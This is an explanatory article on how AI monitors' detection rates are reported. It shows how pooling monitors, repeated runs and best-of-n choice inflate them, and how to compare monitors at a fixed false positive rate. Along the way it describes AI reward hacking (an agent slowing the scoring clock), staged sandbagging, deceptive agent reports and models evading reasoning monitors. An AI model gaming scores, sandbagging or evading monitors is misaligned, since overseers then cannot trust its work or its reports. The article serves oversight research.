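# How pooling several monitors inflates reported detection rates for AI misbehavior

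## What does a monitor's detection rate measure?

An AI monitor is a system that examines what another AI system does and scores it for misbehavior. The monitor is usually a language model prompted with a description of what to look for, but sometimes it is a smaller classifier trained on examples. Monitors became important once companies began to run AI systems as agents, which work through long tasks on their own, writing code, running commands and opening files faster than a person could follow. An early account, OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), described a language model that read other models' reasoning and caught them subverting tests, deceiving users and giving up on hard problems. In November 2026, monika_j and Hobbhahn's *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* called AI monitors the main form of oversight for the agents that developers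 run inside their own companies.

Developers and researchers summarize how well a monitor works with its detection rate, the share of misbehaving cases that it flags. Statisticians call this recall, or the true positive rate. The same monitor can have different detection rates depending on its alert threshold, which cases are in the test, and what the evaluators count as a catch.

### What monitors read and look for

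A monitor may read all or part of a transcript, the full record of one AI session. The transcript includes the user's request, the agent's outputs and its tool calls, which are the commands an agent uses to run code, search files or operate other software. With many recent models, it also includes written reasoning (the "chain of thought"), text the model produces for itself before it answers or acts. Some monitors instead read the model's activations, the numbers inside the network while it computes.

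A monitor's detection rate depends a good deal on what the monitor can read. In OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), which tested monitors across 24 environments, those that read the model's reasoning far outperformed those that saw only actions and outputs. That advantage may not last. In its 2026 safety overview of the model GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that models of this class could evade its reasoning monitors under adversarial conditions, mainly when researchers told them to try. The company no longer relies on one kind of reading. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system that starts with probes on the model's activations, followed by a model that reviews, an agent that investigates, and finally people.

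Tests of monitors need a definition of misbehavior, and three terms recur:

- **Reward hacking** is getting a high score by exploiting the way the task is scored, without doing the task as intended.
- **Sandbagging** is deliberately performing below one's ability, for instance to look like a weaker model in a test.
- **Sabotage** is deliberately spoiling the work while appearing to help.

A transcript from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, gives an example of the first term. The agent's task was to make a program run faster. Instead, it replaced the clock that the scoring script would use with one that ran at a thousandth of the true speed, so any program would have seemed fast.

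Under all three definitions, misbehavior can look like ordinary failure. An agent that gives up early may be sandbagging or may be stuck, and a score that exceeds the real progress may come from cheating or from an honest mistake. A monitor therefore needs to flag misbehavior without flagging honest failures, but the detection rate measures only the share of misbehavior it flags.

### How the threshold sets the rate

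Suppose a monitor reads 200 transcripts, 100 with misbehavior and 100 harmless, and scores each from 1 (nothing suspicious) to 5 (clear misbehavior). The numbers below are invented. The last three columns show the results if the monitor raises an alert for every transcript with that row's score or higher.

| Score | Misbehaving transcripts with this score | Harmless transcripts with this score | Detection rate | False positive rate | Precision |
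|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 1 | 50% | 1% | 98% |
| 4 | 25 | 4 | 75% | 5% | 94% |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | 85% | 15% | 85% |
| 2 | 8 | 20 | 93% | 35% | 73% |
| 1 | 7 | 65 | 100% | 100% | 50% |

The threshold is the score above which the monitor raises an alert. With a threshold just under 4, the monitor flags the 50 misbehaving transcripts that scored 5 and the 25 that scored 4. Its detection rate is 75 out of 100, or 75%. It also flags 1 + 4 = 5 harmless transcripts, and so its false positive rate, the share of harmless cases that it flags, is 5%. Precision is the share of alerts that are real misbehavior, here 75 out of 80, or 94%. (Precision looks this good partly because half of the transcripts misbehave. In real use the share is far smaller: Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, found severe cases of each of two behaviors in around 2% of 8,600 coding sessions.)

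Lowering the threshold keeps every flagged transcript flagged and adds new ones, so neither rate can fall, and in practice both rise. Moving one step down the table adds 10 catches and 10 false alarms, and the next step adds 8 catches and 20 false alarms. At the bottom, the monitor flags everything and has a detection rate of 100%, as would a program that labeled every transcript suspicious regardless of its content. A high rate below 100% doesn't prove skill either. A program that flagged 96% of transcripts at random would catch about 96% of the misbehavior and also flag about 96% of the harmless work.

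To compare monitors without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the detection rate against the false positive rate at every threshold). It equals the probability that a random misbehaving case scores higher than a random harmless one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The table gives 100 × 100 = 10,000 such pairs. Each of the 50 misbehaving transcripts with a score of 5 scores higher than 99 harmless ones and ties with one, which adds 50 × 99.5 = 4,975 to the count. The other rows bring the total to 9,127.5, so the AUROC is 9,127.5 / 10,000, or about 0.91.

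The AUROC has its own weakness because it averages over thresholds that nobody would use. A team that can tolerate false alarms on 5% of harmless transcripts doesn't need to know how the monitor performs at 35%. The useful figure for that team is the detection rate at a stated false positive rate.

A small experiment shows how much the members of such a pair can differ. In *Hacking or Just Failing?*, Kezendirane (2026) gave an agent the bookkeeping task of reconciling orders with delivery records. The visible score was the share of orders marked complete, and the agent could inflate it by dropping difficult orders from the list or by marking work complete that it had not done. Among 60 sessions, 14 contained such an attempt and 35 were honest failures. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters then judged the sessions under two prompts, using a threshold of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 for both.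 Under one prompt, it caught 13 of the 14 attempts and flagged 20 of the 35 honest failures. Under the other, it caught 4 attempts and flagged none of the honest failures.

The monitor's detection rate was 93% or 29% depending on the prompt, mostly because the prompt changed how easily it raised an alert. The AUROC, which Kezendirane computed against only those honest failures whose score also overstated their progress, changed much less, from 0.70 to 0.64. A more capable monitor, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, caught 9 of the 14 under the second prompt with one false alarm among the 35, and its AUROC was 0.80. Ranking the three by detection rate would put the monitor that flagged more than half of the honest failures first. With only 14 positive cases, these figures are imprecise (the 95% interval for 9 out of 14 is 39% to 84%), but chance is unlikely to explain such large differences in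 false alarms.

The threshold can also be a rule for counting labels. In *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026), an AI auditor labels single actions as benign, suspicious or malicious, and a session is flagged if it collects one malicious label or three suspicious ones. The auditor flagged 81.5% of unsafe sessions and 11.8% of safe ones. A cheaper version, in which tuned rules decided when to call the auditor, flagged 72.8% and 5.9%. The cheaper version halves the false alarms for about nine points of detection, and a team with few reviewers might well prefer it, even though it looks worse on detection rate alone.

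### Two evaluations of single monitors

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of models as monitors. Its benchmark has 3,010 samples in 1,505 pairs. Each pair contains two responses to the same kind of request, only one of which shows misbehavior, so a monitor cannot succeed merely by noticing that a topic is sensitive. The samples cover violations of safety rules and permissions (1,172 samples), answers swayed by a misleading cue such as a user's confident wrong opinion (962), and specification gaming (876), which includes reward hacking. The paper tests 12 proprietary and 10 open models as monitors and reports a miss rate (1 minus the detection rate) and a false alarm rate (the false positive rate).

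Across the 22 models, those that missed less tended to flag more harmless work. The two rates had a moderate correlation of −0.54. Squaring that gives 0.29, so a straight line through the points accounts for about 29% of the variation in miss rates. Much of the rest presumably reflects differences in quality, since a few models, including GLM-4.7 and Grok-4-Fast, did comparatively well on both rates, while many others did worse on both than at least one other model. Still, a ranking by detection rate would partly reflect how readily each model flags work.

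The effect is easier to see within a single model. These monitors answered yes or no, so they had no numerical threshold to adjust, but changing the wording of the prompt had much the same result. One prompt asked only for a verdict, and another also asked the monitor to quote its evidence. Switching to the second prompt raised Gemini-2.5-Flash's detection rate from 85% to 93%, but it also raised the share of harmless samples flagged from 36% to 58%. A report that gave only detection rates would show this as an improvement, even though the gap between the two rates shrank from 49 points to 35. With the second prompt, DeepSeek-V3 had a miss rate of 0.00 on safety violations, which its developers could truthfully have advertised as a 100% detection rate, but it also flagged 69% of the harmless samples in that group.

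A prompt change can also reduce both misses and false alarms. When Qwen3-14B had to quote evidence, its miss rate fell from 30% to 20% and its false alarm rate fell from 39% to 36%. A higher detection rate can therefore be real progress, but one has to check the false alarm rate to find out.

The benchmark also shows that a monitor's detection rate depends heavily on the kind of misbehavior tested. Yang and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, as a monitor using examples of insecure code. On new samples of the same kind, its miss rate fell from 59% to 0%, with 3% false alarms. But the same monitor missed 86% of specification gaming in code.

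METR's dataset, MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts), is closer to the work of real agents. It has 10,919 transcripts of 21 models on 403 software and research tasks. People reviewed 2,690 of them and found misbehavior or some other behavior of interest in 1,676 and none in 1,014. METR presumes the other 8,229 are harmless, with an estimated error of 6%, and tested its monitors only on the reviewed transcripts. Models did the reward hacking without being told to, but there are only 103 examples. Most of the sandbagging is staged. Researchers told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform, and had a second model delete any mention of the instruction from Claude's reasoning.

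Each monitor gave a score from 0 to 10. The best reached an AUROC of 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging. At a false positive rate of 5%, the best detection rates were 87% for reward hacking and 78% for sandbagging. METR chose 5% because that is roughly the share of runs its staff have time to review during an evaluation. For reward hacking in the reviewed transcripts, these rates mean catching about 90 of the 103 hacks and flagging about 51 of the 1,014 harmless runs. Even with an AUROC of 0.96, the monitor would miss 13 hacks, or about one in eight.

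Some of the missed hacks were not subtle. A monitor built on OpenAI's o4-mini gave the run with the slowed clock a score of 0 and praised the agent's "valid algorithmic optimizations". The monitors also scored most transcripts at 0 or 10 and rarely in between, so changing the threshold has little effect. A hack with a score of 0 is missed at every threshold except one that flags every transcript.

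METR warns against reading too much into its rates. The staged sandbagging is often obvious, and a model that hid its intentions better would be harder to catch. The main results also rest on a fairly easy comparison, between each behavior and entirely benign runs. Performance dropped, especially for reward hacking, when METR added transcripts with other kinds of odd behavior. *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), shows how much the choice of test cases can matter. AISI generated artificial attacks by different methods and found that the same monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of the successful ones, depending on the method.

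### A headline rate

Suppose a developer announces, "Our monitors caught 96% of attempts." This may be true even if no single monitor caught close to 96%, because the developer may have counted an attempt as caught if any one of several monitors flagged it. The statement also doesn't give the number of times the monitors ran, or whether the figure comes from a typical run or the best one. An "attempt" might be one command, one try at a forbidden goal, or a session of several hundred actions in which a single flag anywhere was enough. Finally, the statement omits the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless transcripts the monitors flagged. The invented monitor in the table has a detection rate of 93% when it flags 35 of the 100 harmless transcripts, and the only setting that would take it past 96% flags all 100.

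## What happens when any one of several monitors can raise the alarm?

If two monitors each catch 80% of attempts, and the second catches 80% of those the first misses, only 4% escape both. A developer that counts an attempt as caught when either monitor flags it can then report a 96% detection rate, even though neither monitor has improved.

Under the any-alarm rule, a case counts as flagged if at least one of several monitors flags it. The group's pooled detection rate is the share of misbehaving cases it flags. The rule applies to harmless cases too, so the group's pooled false positive rate is at least as high as the highest rate among its monitors. A report that gives the pooled detection rate alongside the false positive rates of the single monitors includes the gain in detection but omits any increase in false positives.

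### Independent monitors

Suppose there are n monitors. Monitor 1 has detection rate d₁ and false positive rate f₁, monitor 2 has d₂ and f₂, and so on. Monitor 1 misses a misbehaving case with probability 1 − d₁, and the group misses it only if every monitor does. If the monitors err independently, so that a miss by one makes a miss by another neither more nor less likely, the probability that all of them miss is the product of the individual miss rates. Everything else is a catch:

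pooled detection rate = 1 − (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂) … (1 − dₙ)

A harmless case escapes a false alarm only if every monitor stays silent, so the same reasoning gives:

pooled false positive rate = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − fₙ)

If five independent monitors each have a detection rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 2%, pooling them raises the detection rate to 99.0% and the false positive rate to 9.6%. The probability that all five miss a misbehaving case is 0.4⁵, or about 0.010, and the probability that none of them flags a harmless case is 0.98⁵, or about 0.904. On 1,000 harmless transcripts, the group would raise about 96 false alarms, compared with 20 for a single monitor.

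| Number of monitors | Pooled detection rate | Pooled false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 84.0% | 4.0% |
| 3 | 93.6% | 5.9% |
| 5 | 99.0% | 9.6% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 18.3% |

The second monitor adds 24 points of detection for 2 points of false positives, which most teams would gladly accept. The fifth adds 1.5 points of detection for 1.8 points of false positives. By then few undetected cases remain, while most harmless cases have yet to set off any alarm. (The formula also covers repeated runs of one monitor and alarms added up over the steps of a transcript, though independence is a worse assumption there.)

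Pooling raises the reported detection rate even when the monitors can't tell misbehavior from harmless work. If five programs each independently flag 45% of cases at random, the chance that none of them flags a given case is 0.55⁵, or about 0.05. Together they therefore flag about 95% of misbehavior and about 95% of harmless work.

### Shared misses, separate false alarms

Real monitors are rarely independent, so their individual detection rates give only a range for the pooled rate. The pooled rate is at least the highest individual rate, because the group flags everything that its best monitor flags. It is at most the sum of the individual rates, or 100% if the sum is larger, because each monitor can add no more than its own catches.

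If two monitors each catch 80% of misbehavior, the pooled rate, meaning the share caught by at least one of them, can be anywhere from 80% to 100%. Out of 100 attempts, each monitor misses 20. If both miss the same 20, the pooled rate is 80%. If their misses are independent, they share about 4 and the pooled rate is about 96%. If they share none, the pooled rate is 100%. The individual rates are the same in all three situations, so finding the pooled rate requires checking each attempt to see whether both monitors missed it.

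The five monitors from the table could have a pooled detection rate anywhere from 60% to 100%, and a pooled false positive rate from 2% to 10%. Assuming the monitors are independent, the pooled false positive rate is 9.6%, which is close to the top of its range because rare events seldom coincide by chance. The detection rate could fall much further than the false positive rate if the monitors are not independent.

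One reason the independence assumption fails is that some cases are harder than others. Suppose each of the five monitors catches 95% of easy cases and 25% of hard ones, and half of the cases are hard, so each monitor catches 60% overall. Even if their errors are independent within each group, the five together catch nearly all the easy cases but only 76% of the hard ones. The pooled rate is therefore 88%, not the 99% expected if their errors were independent across all cases. If a fifth of misbehavior leaves no trace in anything the monitors read, no number of monitors will catch more than 80% except by flagging at random.

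Language models also make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on a multiple-choice test with three wrong options per question. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Pairs of more accurate models agreed more, even after the researchers accounted for shared developers, so better models may not be more diverse.

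The study also has a simulation that comes closer to monitors missing the same case than agreement on a wrong answer does. Up to 20 simulated firms each used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants for the same job, and each interviewed the top quarter. If the rankings were independent, the share of applicants rejected by all 20 firms would be 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. The actual share was around 20%. If the firms are treated as monitors, 20 screeners that each flagged a quarter of cases together flagged about 80%, while the formula for independent monitors predicts 99.7%. Some of the overlap is not error, since some applicants were a poor fit and several firms could draw the same model. Even so, multiplying the miss rates would have given a combined flag rate that was far too high.

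Monitors can agree on real attacks but raise different false alarms, which add up when the monitors are pooled. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) had five models search computer security logs for signs of an attack, a job much like reading an agent's commands. Across four tasks, it counted 350 distinct false alarms that came from only one or two of the models, and 19 that came from four or more. An any-alarm rule would report all of them. In one set of logs, all five models found both instances of data theft. Two of the models raised no false alarms, and the others raised 4, 10 and 22. Under an any-alarm rule, the five would still find the same two thefts but raise between 22 and 36 false alarms, depending on how many overlap.

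Monitors that consult different sources have the same problem. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, tested systems that look for citations invented by AI. GPT-5.1 with access to three databases of papers caught 96.7% of the faulty citations but also flagged 47.8% of the correct ones. Without the databases, GPT-5.1 still flagged 41.1% of the correct citations, but for Claude Sonnet 4.6 a lookup tool multiplied the false positive rate by about 3.4. The researchers attribute the false positives to an implicit any-alarm rule, in which the models tended to flag a citation as soon as one database had no match. Every database lacks some real papers, and each lacks different ones, so under this rule checking more databases leads to more false alarms. Results improved when a citation had to be missing from several databases before it was flagged.

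If the monitors miss the same cases but raise false alarms on different ones, the detection rate of an any-alarm rule stays near its lower limit while the false positive rate moves toward its upper limit.

### The Sentinel Agents tests

In *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems*, Gosmar and Dahl (2026) tested a rule that flags a message between AI agents if any one monitor raises an alarm. They published enough counts to show where the catches and false alarms came from. Their corpus has 500 attacks and 500 harmless messages, all written by a language model. The attacks include attempts to override an agent's instructions, steal data and spread false statements.

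Three components could raise an alarm. The first was a set of four text patterns ("rules") that matched typical attack phrases. The second was a behavioral check for bursts of messages, repeated probing and abnormal message lengths. The third was a small language model, either Gemma 4 12B or Qwen3 8B, which scored each message for five kinds of risk and flagged messages that scored above fixed thresholds.

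On their own, the rules caught 26.0% of attacks and flagged 10.0% of harmless messages. The behavioral check caught 5.6% of attacks and flagged no harmless messages. The two caught none of the same attacks, so together they caught 31.6%, the sum of their separate rates.

Gemma 4 alone caught 419 of the 500 attacks (83.8%) and flagged 57 harmless messages (11.4%). Adding the rules and the behavioral check caught no additional attacks but raised the number of harmless messages flagged to 84. The formula for independent monitors predicts a detection rate of 88.7%. The system fell short of that rate because Gemma had already caught all 180 attacks that the researchers had classed as easy, and the rules matched 130 of those and none of the medium or hard ones. The rules also flagged 50 harmless messages, 27 of which Gemma had not flagged.

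Qwen3 flagged far fewer messages under the same thresholds. Alone, it caught 43.4% of attacks and flagged 2.2% of harmless messages. Adding the other two components raised detection to 55.2%, but it also raised the false positive rate about fivefold, to 11.6%. In the published counts, the behavioral check added 28 catches and no false alarms, while the rules added 31 catches and 47 false alarms.

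Gosmar and Dahl then recombined the stored results in other ways.

| Rule for flagging a message | Gemma 4: detection rate | Gemma 4: false positive rate | Qwen3: detection rate | Qwen3: false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 83.8% | 11.4% | 43.4% | 2.2% |
| Any of the three components | 83.8% | 16.8% | 55.2% | 11.6% |
| Rules and language model both | 26.0% | 4.6% | 19.8% | 0.6% |
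| At least two of the three | 31.6% | 4.6% | 19.8% | 0.6% |
| Cascade | 83.8% | 11.4% | 46.4% | 4.6% |

Requiring agreement removed most of the false alarms but also most of the catches, because the rules could not flag medium or hard attacks. In the cascade, only two of the four text patterns could flag a message on their own, and the language model classified the rest. The researchers chose those two patterns based on their wording, before counting any results. With Gemma 4, the cascade matched the detection results of the model alone and avoided calling the model on 89 of the 1,000 messages. This saved time, since Gemma 4 took over nine seconds per message on a laptop.

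These numbers depend heavily on the corpus. The researchers deliberately wrote harmless messages that contain the phrases the rules look for, and tool-abuse attacks that avoid them, so the rules probably look worse here than they would in ordinary traffic. The behavioral check probably looks better than it would in ordinary traffic, because nearly all conversations in the corpus consist of a single message, so it had little chance to raise a false alarm. In a separate test on longer conversations, it flagged 25 of 50 harmless ones.

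### Comparing at the same false positive rate

Combining monitors can still improve detection. If the five monitors from the first table are independent, they catch 99.0% of misbehavior with 9.6% false positives. One monitor with its threshold lowered to give the same false positive rate would probably catch only about 84%, so pooling would add about 15 percentage points. This rough estimate assumes that the single monitor catches 60% at a false positive rate of 2%, and that its scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for harmless cases and one for misbehavior. But if all five monitors miss the same cases and only their false alarms are independent, the pool catches 60% with 9.6% false positives, and the team would do much better with one monitor and a lower threshold.

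A combination of monitors improves on its best member only if it catches more misbehavior at the same false positive rate or the same cost. Comparing detection rates without matching either one gives the combination credit simply for raising more alarms.

There is also a minimum that any combination should beat. Barreno, Cardenas and Tygar (2007), in *Optimal ROC Curve for a Combination of Classifiers*, show that anyone can raise a monitor's detection rate by flagging some of the remaining cases at random. If a monitor has rates d and f, random extra alarms that bring its false positive rate up to F give it a detection rate of

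d + (1 − d)(F − f) / (1 − f)

For Qwen3, adding random alarms until the false positive rate reached 11.6% would have raised detection from 43.4% to 48.8%. The combination reached 55.2%, which is 6.4 points higher, and the behavioral check's 28 catches account for 5.6 of those points. The text patterns caused all of the extra false alarms and did little better than random flagging. For Gemma 4, adding random alarms until the false positive rate reached 16.8% would have raised detection to 84.8%, one point more than the combination achieved.

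Gosmar and Dahl also compared pooling with a harder baseline, which was to lower Qwen3's own thresholds. They chose how far to lower them on one half of the corpus and tested the result on the other half, where detection rose from 39.7% to 68.9% and the false positive rate rose from 1.6% to 4.1%. That is 29 points more detection with 2.5 points more false positives, whereas the any-alarm rule had added 12 points of detection and 9 points of false positives on the full corpus. Qwen3's own scores already contained most of the information that the other detectors seemed to add.

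The longer conversations gave the opposite result. Of 50 adversarial conversations, the rules flagged 23 and the behavioral check flagged 40. Together they flagged all 50, more than the roughly 45 expected if they were independent, because they were good at catching different attacks. The rules caught every conversation in which the attacker switched senders, and the behavioral check caught every one with repeated probing or a burst of messages. The rules raised no false alarms, so the pooled false positive rate stayed at the behavioral check's 50%. This combination passes the test because it raised detection from 80% to 100% without raising the false positive rate. It would still be hard to use because it flagged half of the harmless conversations.

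At a fixed false positive rate, a pool of monitors can score lower than one of its members. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave agents everyday tasks under pressure, such as returning a purchase when the tools fail, and checked whether their reports to the user were honest. They trained three probes, which are simple classifiers on a model's activations, one for each kind of deception: false claims, concealment and evasive wording. At a false positive rate of 2% per harmless turn, the probe for false claims caught 56.8% of the sessions with false claims, while a combined detector, which raised an alarm if any probe did, caught 35.9% of the sessions with any kind of deception.

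The likely reason is that false alarms from all three probes count toward the same 2% limit. Each probe therefore needs a stricter threshold than it would have alone, and the probes for concealment and evasion had almost nothing to catch, since 37 of the 39 deceptive sessions contained false claims. The combined detector was scored on two more sessions than the single probe, but that cannot explain a fall from 21 catches to 14. At a false positive rate of 5%, the single probe caught all 37 of its sessions, and the combined detector caught 29 of 39. A team that cares about concealment may still want all three probes, but the wider coverage weakens detection of false claims, the most common kind of deception in these sessions.

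### The likelihood-ratio rule

By a long-established general result in statistics, the best way to combine monitors is to rank all patterns of their outputs by likelihood ratio and flag from the top down until the false positive rate reaches its limit. This isn't always the same as an any-alarm rule. A pattern might be "monitor 1 flags and monitor 2 doesn't", and its likelihood ratio is the share of misbehaving cases that show it divided by the share of harmless cases that show it. A ratio of 10 means that the pattern is ten times as common among misbehaving cases as among harmless ones.

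The Neyman-Pearson lemma states that no other rule catches more misbehavior within the same limit. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) presents it as the solution to exactly this problem, maximizing the true positive rate under an upper bound on the false positive rate. The reasoning resembles shopping on a fixed budget. The budget is the number of false alarms that a team can accept, each pattern offers some catches at a price in false alarms, and the likelihood ratio is the number of catches per unit of price. Whoever buys the best value first ends up with the most catches. (If the last pattern would exceed the budget, the rule flags only a random part of it.)

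In the Sentinel Agents data, for example, every message falls into one of four groups if we leave out the behavioral check. There are as many attacks as harmless messages overall, so the ratio of attacks to harmless messages in each group is that group's likelihood ratio.

| Who flagged the message | Gemma 4: attacks / harmless | Ratio | Qwen3: attacks / harmless | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and model | 130 / 23 | 5.7 | 99 / 3 | 33 |
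| Model only | 289 / 34 | 8.5 | 118 / 8 | 15 |
| Rules only | 0 / 27 | 0 | 31 / 47 | 0.66 |
| Neither | 81 / 416 | 0.19 | 252 / 442 | 0.57 |

With Gemma 4, a message that only the rules flagged was less suspicious than one that nothing flagged. The likelihood-ratio rule would flag such messages last, but the any-alarm rule flags them all. With Qwen3, a message that only the rules flagged was slightly more suspicious than one that nothing flagged (0.66 against 0.57), which is why the any-alarm rule did little better than chance. When both the rules and Qwen3 flagged a message, it was almost certainly an attack. A reviewer with little time would want to see those messages first, but an any-alarm rule doesn't distinguish them from messages that only one monitor flagged.

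The ratios also show why it helps to have monitors that err on different cases. Take two independent monitors, each with a detection rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 2%. The ratio is 900 if both flag a case, 12 if only one does and 0.17 if neither does, so the pair sorts cases into three clearly different groups. If the second monitor is a copy of the first, they always agree, and the ratio is 30 when they flag a case and 0.41 when they don't. Those are the same ratios one monitor gives, so paying to run the copy doesn't help sort the cases.

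Barreno and colleagues proved that when monitors are independent, answer only yes or no, and are each better than chance, the any-alarm rule is always among the best possible rules, as is the rule that all monitors must agree. Which one to use depends on how many false alarms a team can accept. The proof requires independence. In one of their constructed examples without it, a case that neither monitor flags is more suspicious than a case that exactly one flags, so the any-alarm rule ranks the two in the wrong order.

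With n monitors there are 2ⁿ possible patterns of alarms, which means 32 for five monitors and 1,024 for ten. A team has to estimate how common each pattern is in misbehavior and in harmless work. Because tests of AI monitors often have only a few dozen positive cases, many patterns will never occur in them.

Most monitors give scores, which hold more information than a yes or a no. Medical researchers face the same problem when they combine several blood markers into one test. *Combining Biomarkers by Maximizing the True Positive Rate* (2019) starts from the known result that the best combination is the likelihood ratio, or anything that ranks patients in the same order. For two markers with bell-shaped distributions, it derives this combination as a weighted sum of the markers, their squares and their product. If the distributions have the same spread and correlation in sick and healthy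 people, the squares and product drop out. A weighted average of two monitors' scores is therefore often a reasonable approximation, and it lets a strong suspicion from one monitor count for more than a weak one.

### Gains at a fixed cost

A team has to pay both to run monitors and to review their alarms, so spending more on one leaves less for the other. *Combining Cost Constrained Runtime Monitors for AI Safety* (2025) optimizes the two together. Given each monitor's cost and accuracy, its algorithm searches for the plan that catches the most misbehavior within an average budget. It tries the possible orders and conditions for running the monitors, and for each one uses the likelihood ratio to choose which outputs to act on. In a code review setting, the best plan caught more than twice as much misbehavior as a naive baseline. The study also found that two monitors together can outperform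 either one alone across the trade-off between cost and detection. This gain cannot come simply from spending more or raising more alarms, because the plans being compared have to fit the same budget.

In a worked example by the same researchers, the first monitor is a probe that costs almost nothing, the second is a black-box monitor that costs $1 per use, and the budget is an average of $1 per harmless output, including audits. The best plan runs the probe on every output, audits those with very high scores, and stops checking those with low scores. It runs the second monitor only on outputs with scores in between, which 19.6% of harmless outputs receive, and then uses a likelihood ratio from both scores to decide whether to audit. The plan audits 4% of harmless outputs and 93.7% of misbehaving ones. Running the second monitor on every output would have used the whole budget, leaving nothing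 for audits.

One objection to this approach is that the likelihood ratios come from test data, and real misbehavior may look different. A model that worked out the rule could also aim for scores that don't trigger an audit. Some estimated rules give a middling score higher audit priority than a high one, which may only reflect noise in a small sample. Smoother estimates, which never make an audit less likely as the score rises, reduce that risk. In the example, they lowered the detection rate only from 93.8% to 93.2%, which seems a small loss for a rule that is easier to trust.

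*HALLMARK* reports another combination that outperformed each of its monitors. A rule-based citation checker caught 82.0% of faulty citations and flagged 5.1% of correct ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone caught 91.6% and flagged 16.1%. When the checker passed only its uncertain cases to Sonnet, which could then look up papers, the two caught 99.0% and flagged 3.7%. The researchers developed the checker alongside the benchmark and treat these results as an upper bound. Still, the design avoids the any-alarm problem because Sonnet can't raise a false alarm on a citation that the checker has already verified.

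The gain is smaller for false success, a common failure in which an agent reports finishing a task that, according to the records, it didn't finish. A typical case is a customer service agent announcing a refund that never went through. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026), which introduces the term, compares language model judges with a simple detector trained on the words and word pairs in the agent's messages. The detector had an AUROC of about 0.83, compared with 0.64 for the best judge.

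When each flagged the most suspicious 10% of its cases, the detector found 72% of false successes and the judge found 13%. This comparison is not quite fair because the two had different test sets. The published detection rates and precision imply that about 7% of the detector's cases were false successes, compared with about 45% of the judge's. The same figures imply false positive rates of about 5% for the detector and 8% for the judge, so the detector is still far ahead when false positive rates are compared.

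Even so, the weak judge and the detector each caught some cases that the other missed, and their scores had a correlation of only 0.41. A 75/25 weighted mix of the scores raised the AUROC from 0.834 to 0.855. Because the AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, this improvement cannot come from raising more alarms. Advani calls it modest, and it requires a call to the judge, which takes about four seconds, compared with about a millisecond per case for the detector.

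## How do repeated runs and picking the best result raise the rate?

A language model can judge the same transcript differently on each run, so even a team with a single monitor can collect several results and choose which to report. The team might count a case as caught if any of ten runs flags it, which applies the any-alarm rule to one monitor. It can use the same rule in deployment if it accepts the extra false alarms. The team might also try 20 prompts on a test set and publish the detection rate of the best one, a practice known as best-of-n. That rate is partly luck, so it will probably be lower on new cases.

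### Counting a catch by any run

The habit of counting any success comes from tests of models that write code. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) gave OpenAI's Codex models 164 programming problems with unit tests, which are small programs that check whether a solution works. They used pass@k, a measure from earlier work that counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts passes the tests. Codex-S solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt each and 77.5% with 100 attempts each.

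Making exactly k attempts per problem gives a noisy estimate. Chen and colleagues therefore made n = 200 attempts and calculated how often a random group of k would include a success. If c of the n attempts pass, then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain only failures. The score for the whole benchmark is the average over problems.

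The same calculation works for a monitor. Suppose 3 of 10 runs flag a transcript that contains misbehavior. There are 120 ways to choose three of the ten runs, and 35 of those groups contain no flag, so the chance that at least one of three runs flags the transcript is 1 − 35/120, or 71%. Putting the measured rate of 30% into the formula for independent monitors gives 1 − 0.7³, or 66%. Chen and colleagues showed that this method underestimates the chance on average, because it in effect allows the same run to be drawn twice.

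Using the average rate across all cases causes a larger error in the other direction. At 37.7% per attempt, 100 independent attempts would almost certainly include at least one success. But Codex-S failed all 100 attempts on 22.5% of the problems, because some problems were too hard for it.

*τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark for agents that deal with customers, introduced the opposite measure, pass^k. This is the chance that all k attempts succeed, which the benchmark estimates as C(c, k) / C(n, k). In the monitor example, only one of the 120 possible groups of three runs consists entirely of flags, so the chance that all three runs flag the transcript is 0.8%. The same ten runs give a rate of 71%, 30% or 0.8%, depending on whether a catch requires a flag from at least one of three runs, from a single run or from all three. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an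 agent that succeeds in 75% of trials. If the trials are independent, the agent has about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row and a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three trials.

Repeated runs on the same case usually agree more often than they would if they were independent. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) explains mathematically that if something shared between runs, such as the difficulty of the case, raises or lowers their chances of success together, the chance that all succeed is higher than the formula for independent runs predicts. By the same argument, the chance that at least one succeeds is lower. The paper proposes using the size of the gap between actual and predicted results to check whether repeated runs can count as separate trials.

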